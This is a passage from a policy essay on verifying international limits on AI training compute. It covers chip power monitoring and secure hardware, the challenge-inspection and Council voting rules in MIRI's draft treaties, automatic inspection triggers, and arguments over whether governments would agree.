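The weak point of Kimpson's method is the recording of permitted work. When he included 90 seconds of training in the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm threshold, the software missed one type of hidden training and raised no extra alarms to warn anyone. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recording on the operator's own hardware. They would need to record over several days, because the pattern of the same permitted work varies from day to day. Apart from that visit, the method intrudes very little,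 because a trace of electric current contains no code or weights.

Kimpson tested one chip, far fewer than a data center has. His model had 168 million parameters, about 1/200 as many as Olmo 3. His software also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if 10,000 chips each had a sensor that raised false alarms that often, inspectors would get more than 1,100 an hour. Even a correct alarm would show only that a chip was doing something undeclared, which might be a new, lawful service.

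Power readings may be more useful for compute accounting, as a rough check on the total that the operator declares.

### Chips that log their own work

The most complete records would come from the chips. Baker and colleagues describe two features that could produce them. Secure boot lets a chip run only approved system software, which could log the chip's activity and sign the log with a secret key stored in the chip. Confidential Computing lets two sides submit encrypted data to a program that both have read, and learn only its output. Inspectors could use it to test a model without seeing its weights or showing the developer the test questions.

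Some of this technology already exists. By 2025 Nvidia, Huawei and Google had introduced or announced versions of Confidential Computing, and the UK AI Security Institute had used it in a pilot project with Anthropic and OpenMined, an organisation that develops privacy software. But these products protect customers from ordinary thieves. Under a treaty, the attacker might be the state that owns the chips, which would have them in its own laboratories and could spend years extracting a key. That state might also suspect that the foreign manufacturer had built in a back door. Baker and colleagues expected that attackers could hack the existing versions, and that states might have to replace insecure chips.

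Scher and Thiergart suggest a way to avoid replacing existing chips. A separate secure processor would sit beside each chip, inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. The processor could save copies of the chip's memory for comparison with the declared work. In 2024 they thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips.

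In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Cankaya describes a two-day workshop in Berkeley with about forty participants. They mostly agreed on what to build first, a system in which operators declare their work and inspectors check it with add-on devices and a secure verification cluster, without trusting either side's chips. Cankaya judged that technical demonstrations were still at an early stage and that the field lacked people and money.

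### Sites without monitors

These devices can't record anything at a site where nobody has installed them. A state could train a prohibited model on 10,000 chips in an undeclared building while every fingerprint from its declared sites is genuine. Baker and colleagues treat the search for hidden data centers as a separate task, and point out that a violator will choose whichever route is least well guarded. They would rely partly on intelligence agencies, interviews and whistleblower programmes, which need little new technology but depend on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. A challenge inspection can also help, because an undeclared cluster can be a violation in itself.

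The plan by Baker and colleagues also covers only the use of thousands of chips for several months. It does not cover a three-day run on 10,000 chips, even though such a run would exceed a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP.

Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, propose permanent monitoring as the first layer of an AI treaty and on-site inspections as the second. Anomalies in the monitoring data would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, so no state would have to request one, which is the step at which every chemical weapons case has stopped. But inspections would then depend on an alarm threshold, and if the false alarm rate were close to that in Kimpson's experiment, states would soon resent inspectors as much as they would a state that accused them.

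Monitors would also give fast inspections a more precise purpose. A host can dispute the equipment, as the Soviet Union did at Votkinsk, or let a device fail and delay the repair. The record then has a gap, and both sides know when it began. Inspectors would need to get in before the gap is long enough to hide a run. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes 29 days on 1,000 H100-equivalents but less than three on 10,000, so the chemical treaty's 108 hours would be soon enough at the smaller site but too late at the larger one.

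## What draft AI treaties say about challenge inspections

The most detailed rules for challenge inspections of AI are in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who wrote the book, argue that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every mental task, would kill everyone if developers built it with anything like current methods. The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. It acknowledges that its authors are not policymakers or well versed in international law, and it calls its numbers guesses.

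States would also have to declare every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents and let a new International Superintelligence Agency monitor it. At 40 percent utilisation, 16 of these chips would need five years to reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. A developer who wanted to reach it sooner would have to hide a larger cluster, which would itself be a violation that inspectors could prove by finding the chips. The draft's other limit, 10²³ FLOP for further training of an existing model, is easier to evade because 16 chips could reach it in six months.

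### The inspection clause

Under Article X, an inspection requires "credible information about dangerous AI activities" and majority approval from the agency's Executive Council. The host must then grant access within 24 hours. During that time, officials from the agency or any member state may watch the site and inspect people and vehicles leaving it. The inspectors must be acceptable to both the host and the requesting government. A country can receive at most 20 inspections a year, though a majority of the Council can change that number.

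The draft AI treaty allows 24 hours between notice and entry, while the Chemical Weapons Convention allows up to 120 hours at an undeclared site. Under the draft, surveillance can begin as soon as the agency calls for the inspection, and it covers people on foot, whom chemical weapons inspectors may not search. An official could stop someone from walking out with a disk, but would first have to reach the gate, and a copy of the model can be sent over a network cable in minutes.

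To shorten inspectors' travel time, Article V suggests that they should be able to reach any large cluster within 12 hours from at least one airport with scheduled international flights. The draft offers this only as an example of what accessibility might mean, and applies it to declared facilities. The rule would not help inspectors reach chips hidden at a remote site, because a state hiding them would already be violating the treaty.

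Twenty inspections a year is generous by past standards. In early 1963, Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year under a complete nuclear test ban, and the United States asked for seven (Daley 2026). In *Proving the Negative*, Daley argues that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept. The talks failed to produce a complete ban, and the treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

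### One request, step by step

Suppose country B begins a prohibited training run at 9 a.m. on a Monday, using 5,000 H100-equivalents in an undeclared warehouse. Country A suspects the run and raises the matter at the same moment under Article XI, the draft's dispute procedure. The table shows the fastest course the request could take if B uses all the time the draft allows it.

| Step | Time limit in the draft | Imagined case |
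|---|---|---|
| A tells B, the Council and the agency's head of its concern | None | Monday, 9 a.m. |
| B acknowledges the message | 36 hours | Tuesday, 9 p.m. |
| B explains itself | 5 days | Saturday, 9 a.m. |
| The Council approves an inspection | None | Saturday, 9 a.m., if it decides instantly |
| A and B agree on the inspectors | None | Saturday, if the names are ready |
| B grants access | 24 hours from the agency's call | Sunday, 9 a.m. |
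| Inspectors finish and report | None | Unknown |
| The Council rules on the violation | None | Unknown |

At 40 percent utilisation, 5,000 chips reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over 5.8 days, so the run would cross the limit shortly after 5 a.m. on Sunday. Inspectors would enter about four hours after that, even if the Council decided immediately. In practice, the Council could deliberate for weeks without missing a deadline.

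The drafters gave B five days, half the ten allowed under the Chemical Weapons Convention, because digital developments spread quickly. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* acknowledges in a note on precedents that even five days may be too long.

A might skip the questions and request an inspection on Monday. Article X does not require it to consult B first, but under Article XI a government may request an inspection if its concern remains unresolved. The chemical treaty protects the right to an immediate challenge with the words "without prejudice", and the draft has no equivalent. B could therefore argue that A must wait for B's explanation, as China, Iran and Russia have argued about chemical inspections. If A won that argument and the Council voted the same morning, access would be due on Tuesday at 9 a.m., with the run 17 percent complete. If the Council took four days, as the test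 ban treaty allows, the run would be 86 percent complete by the time access was due.

B could also object to the inspectors. The draft requires the agency to keep lists of people whom governments have approved, and choosing from a full list could take minutes. But it sets no deadline for approving anyone, and no rule for a case in which B rejects everyone A would accept. B could therefore open the warehouse on time even though no inspector had been approved to enter it. The chemical treaty avoids this problem because the accused state can no longer object to inspectors once it has received notice.

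Inspectors who arrived after the run had finished might still find the undeclared cluster. However, B would have known since Monday that A was suspicious, and the draft does not authorise anyone to search departing lorries until Saturday. In those five days B could remove all 625 servers by loading one every eleven or twelve minutes. A could make this less likely by leaving the address out of its first message, but A would still have to give the Council enough evidence to vote on, and B might be a Council member.

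If the chips were still there, Article VII of the draft would require them to be switched off unless the agency could be sure that their use was lawful. Inspectors or other approved means would have to confirm that they stayed off. B would have to show what the chips were doing in order to keep using them. The chemical treaty gives inspectors no comparable power over a suspect factory.

The draft omits much of what the chemical treaty's annex contains, such as how to draw a perimeter, what the host may cover and how long inspectors may stay. It leaves most details to annexes that have not been fully written.

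### Eight votes out of fifteen

The Council would consist of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members. An inspection would need eight votes. Article III gives the permanent members no veto. Unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention, it lets the accused state vote on its own case.

If the United States accused China, with Britain and France in support and Russia opposed, it would need the support of five of the ten elected members. If China accused the United States with only Russia's support among the permanent members, it would need six.

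Like the test ban treaty, the draft has a green-light rule, under which an inspection needs the council's approval. Under the chemical treaty's red-light rule, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council's members vote to stop it, which would be 12 on a council of 15. The table applies both rules to the same votes. It does not account for the chemical treaty's ban on voting by the requesting and inspected states.

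| Votes on the inspection | Draft AI treaty | Chemical treaty's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 7 for, 2 against, 6 abstaining | No inspection | Goes ahead |
| 9 for, 6 absent | No inspection | Goes ahead |
| 4 for, 11 against | No inspection | Goes ahead |
| 3 for, 12 against | No inspection | Stopped |

The nine supporters in the table cannot approve an inspection because the Council needs ten members for a quorum. Six governments could therefore block an inspection by staying away, without having to defend a vote against it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the inspection goes ahead if the council fails to meet.

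Article III requires the Council to vote if it has not reached consensus within 24 hours. But the clause appears among the rules for technical changes, such as a new FLOP limit, and refers to accepting or rejecting "the changes". Applying it to inspection requests as well would remove the longest potential delay in the timetable.

A government would need the Council's approval to inspect a data center but not to attack one. Article XII lets a member with "credible evidence" of an attempt to build superintelligence sabotage or bomb the hardware as a last resort, and the Council reviews the attack afterwards. The member must first try measures such as sanctions, except in urgent cases. A government that could not find eight votes for an inspection might decide that its case was urgent and attack without trying those measures. Three governments bombed Barzah in 2018 without requesting a challenge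 inspection, which would have required a vote under this draft.

### A Council of two

In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues on MIRI's technical governance team published a reworked text, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It keeps the 24-hour access, the surveillance, inspectors acceptable to both sides, the quota of 20, the 36 hours for an acknowledgement and the five days for an explanation. But it replaces the 15-member Council with one that initially has two members, the United States and China, and can approve an inspection only by consensus.

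The United States and China could therefore each veto any inspection on their own territory. They could together order inspections in other countries, so the right would be weaker against the two countries that lead the world in AI development.

Scher and colleagues chose this structure because no agreement could work without the United States and China, and because a small council can change the rules quickly. They also gave both governments other ways to check on each other. Any run above 10²² FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Each government would continue its own intelligence work, and the agreement's technical body would have to share everything it learned with both.

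At declared sites, these rights are stronger than an occasional challenge inspection. They do little about undeclared sites, which only intelligence or an informant is likely to reveal. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) ranks secret data centers as the hardest problem in checking limits on AI research, because a state could use them to test ideas or run AI researchers without being monitored. In a dispute over a suspected site in China or the United States, the country under suspicion would hold the veto.

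Scher and colleagues cite the Chemical Weapons Convention as the model for their inspection clause and quote its right to inspect "any facility or location". No state has used that right, which their notes on the clause do not mention. They argue that without a credible threat of detection, each side would fear that the other was cheating, but the threat is not very credible if the accused state can veto the inspection.

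### Inspections that no state requests

In June 2026, Andersson Sundén and colleagues proposed automatic inspections that would not need an accuser because, they argue, states do not request challenge inspections when a great power backs the suspect. The proposal came out of a two-day research event run by Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament.

A Global AI Monitoring Network would collect data on electricity grids, chip exports and the use of cloud services, plus readings that companies volunteer. Inspectors would follow up anomalies and routinely visit the most important facilities, and member states could still request inspections. The inspectors would work for a new organisation modelled institutionally on the OPCW and technically on the test ban's global sensor network.

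In a 2024 paper, Wasil and colleagues suggested that inspectors could visit data centers periodically, stay there permanently, or come at short notice on suspicion, as OPCW inspectors can. They separately proposed monitoring electricity use to find hidden clusters. They did not make one method trigger another, and they left for future work the questions of who would decide and how. The Uppsala proposal connects inspections and electricity monitoring, but neither proposal sets a deadline for access.

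Other writers in 2026 have suggested parts of such a system. Daley describes a conditional agreement between the United States and China to declare and monitor large training runs rather than cap them. A joint secretariat would compare tamper-evident records with chip inventories and request managed access if the evidence pointed to a violation. He also calls for a "rapid challenge process", because discovering a run after someone has copied the finished model gives no warning.

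*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection of data centers as something governments could begin now, though it requires many staff. It also cites a scale of assurance by Brundage and colleagues whose highest level combines short-notice inspections with continuous monitoring and destructive hardware tests. Brundage and colleagues thought that level was not yet feasible. The two judgements are compatible because sending inspectors into a data center is much easier than being confident that its owner has not deceived them.

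*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) asks how small a violation can get before detection and enforcement stop working, and notes that methods that can find a large data center may miss a facility the size of one rack. This is a problem for the MIRI texts, whose limit of 16 H100-equivalents amounts to two ordinary servers. With cooling, the two servers draw about 22 kilowatts, roughly as much as a public charging point for electric cars, and no analyst would notice that in electricity grid data.

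### What the treaty database can support

The Uppsala proposal draws on a database that the Alva Myrdal Centre maintains under the political scientist Magnus Öberg. Andersson Sundén and colleagues used its records of 99 verification mechanisms from 33 treaties between 1959 and 2015. They found that in two-country treaties, states inspect each other directly in 95 percent of the mechanisms. In treaties with more members, an international organisation carries out the inspections in 47 percent of them. Such organisations also use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other.

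These are good reasons to expect that a treaty with many members would have its own inspectors and that they would rely heavily on sensors, but they do not show that this arrangement catches violators. The percentages describe the mechanisms states agreed to, so a right that nobody has used can count as much as one that inspectors exercise every week. The figures also do not support the claim about powerful patrons. Supporting it would require a record of accusations and of who declined to act on them. The claim fits Syria well but leaves out other reasons for silence, such as the fear that an inspection would find no violation.

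In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues used the same 99 mechanisms and found that only 13 involve a challenge. International bodies conduct nine of those 13, or 69 percent, compared with 21 percent of all the mechanisms. The difference is suggestive, but reclassifying a single mechanism would shift the 69 percent by almost eight points.

*Trust but Quantify* (Miars, Riley and colleagues, 2026) drew a less encouraging lesson from the same database, scoring agreements from 0 to 100 on the strength of their verification. The number of mechanisms and the depth of access counted most, followed by whether a state could delay or refuse an inspection and how much of a weapon's life the checks covered. The two-country treaties START I, New START and INF scored highest, at 54 to 59 points. The Biological Weapons Convention, which has many members, scored 19.

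Miars and colleagues conclude that political symmetry between the two superpowers explains the high scores better than the danger of the weapons does, and that treaties with many members have weaker verification even for equally dangerous weapons. The scores depend on weights the team chose. They measure a treaty's design rather than its results, so New START scores 57 even though Russia stopped admitting inspectors years before the treaty expired. For AI, Miars and colleagues expect reporting duties and triggers for action to be more feasible than deep access to systems and training data, which they think states would find much harder to accept.

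No treaty in these studies provides a test case for inspections that a computer starts after detecting an anomaly. When Miars and colleagues score a trigger as automatic, they mean that the inspected state cannot delay or reject the visit.

### Alarms, secrets and judges

Automatic triggers would spare governments the risks of making an accusation. The MIRI texts go partway toward this by letting the agency's own analysts bring a case to the Council without a request from any state. But the inspectors must be acceptable to the government that requested the inspection, and the texts do not cover cases in which no government requested one.

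The drawback of automatic triggers is false alarms. If a country had 500 monitored sites and each produced one false alarm a year, the result would be 500 inspections, 25 times the quota of 20 in the MIRI texts. To stay within that quota, the average site could produce no more than one false alarm in 25 years. The organisation could make its triggers less sensitive, but it would then miss more violations. Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave the calibration to later work, although their proposal depends on it.

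Frequent alarms would have some benefit. Inspections under the Stockholm Document lost their stigma as they became common, and a company that received a harmless visit every year would have little reason to feel accused. Staffing might then limit the number of inspections. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of international inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

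Commercial and military secrets are harder to protect in an AI inspection than in a chemical plant inspection, because the computers that inspectors need to examine also hold the secrets. Under both MIRI texts, inspectors must take "absolute care" with sensitive information, but neither text describes a procedure for doing so during a challenge inspection. Wasil and colleagues suggest giving inspectors enough access to rule out a prohibited run but not enough to see what the chips are working on. Nobody has yet shown that this is possible against a government determined to cheat.

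Daley explains why better technology may not stop inspections from revealing sensitive information. Records of how a cluster is used could show how quickly a country can mobilise its chips, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do military work. With better analysis, inspectors can learn more of this from the same data, so the host offers less. The other side then becomes less certain and demands more. Daley proposes letting the host check exactly what inspectors collected, kept and disclosed. Even then, he expects some leakage, because intelligence agencies can combine the results with what they already know.

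Neither approach stops powerful states from helping to decide whether they are inspected. The 15-member Council dilutes their influence but lets them vote on their own cases, and the two-member Council gives them a veto. An automatic trigger bypasses the vote, but the host still controls access to the site, and much of the data would come from its own electricity companies and cloud providers. The host could withhold that data, so the rules would also have to treat missing data as an anomaly.

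A red-light vote might be a workable compromise. An alarm would start an inspection unless 12 of the Council's 15 members voted to stop it within a few hours. The Council could cancel an obvious mistake, but no great power could block an inspection with only a few allies. The suspected state could still refuse entry, but the refusal would be an open violation, and other governments would not have to win a vote to establish it.

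### Whether governments would agree

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* that the details of a treaty hardly matter, because the likelihood that any treaty will restrain authoritarian states' leading AI work is "essentially zero". They expect that China would sign intending to cheat, while American courts would enforce the rules in the United States. They also think verification is impossible, since the same model can write a legal brief and, hours later, help with a cyberattack. They want the United States to deny China chips and the machines that make them.

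Their point about models is good, but it applies more to rules on how people use AI than to limits on computing, because a cluster of 5,000 chips is the same size whatever it is used for. Their own policy depends on governments being able to track chips, and they concede that enforcement today has gaps, citing a prosecution in Singapore of sellers who allegedly lied about where servers were going. An inspector looking for hidden clusters would face the same gaps.

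MIRI does not dispute that governments would refuse such a treaty today. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough to halt AI development, and Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) repeated in the version published that July that the political will did not exist. They think leaders would act if they understood the danger, since even a 10 percent chance of human extinction should motivate them. MIRI's May 2026 *Summary* of the agreement says that a lack of political support is true of many policies "right up until it suddenly isn't", and that a crisis, a near miss or public pressure could change minds quickly.

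MIRI also proposes starting with smaller steps. The two countries would first promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin tracking their own chips. They would then open secure channels between officials and notify each other of major training runs. Joint tests of verification methods would come before any binding limits. Daley recommends joint testing too, and points out that scientists spent two decades developing methods for the test ban's verification system, far longer than AI negotiators could wait.

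The disagreement depends largely on what leaders think a country would gain by building superintelligence first. Dodge and Hochberg see advanced AI as a source of national power, which gives the leader strong reason to keep going and its rivals strong reason to cheat. Scher and colleagues expect superintelligence to kill everyone, including its makers, so neither side would gain by cheating. Daley thinks monitoring is plausible only if neither side expects a small lead to become permanent. An inspection clause cannot settle what a country would gain by being first, but it affects how much a government risks by agreeing. Even a country willing to stop if its rival does needs a way to check whether the rival has stopped.
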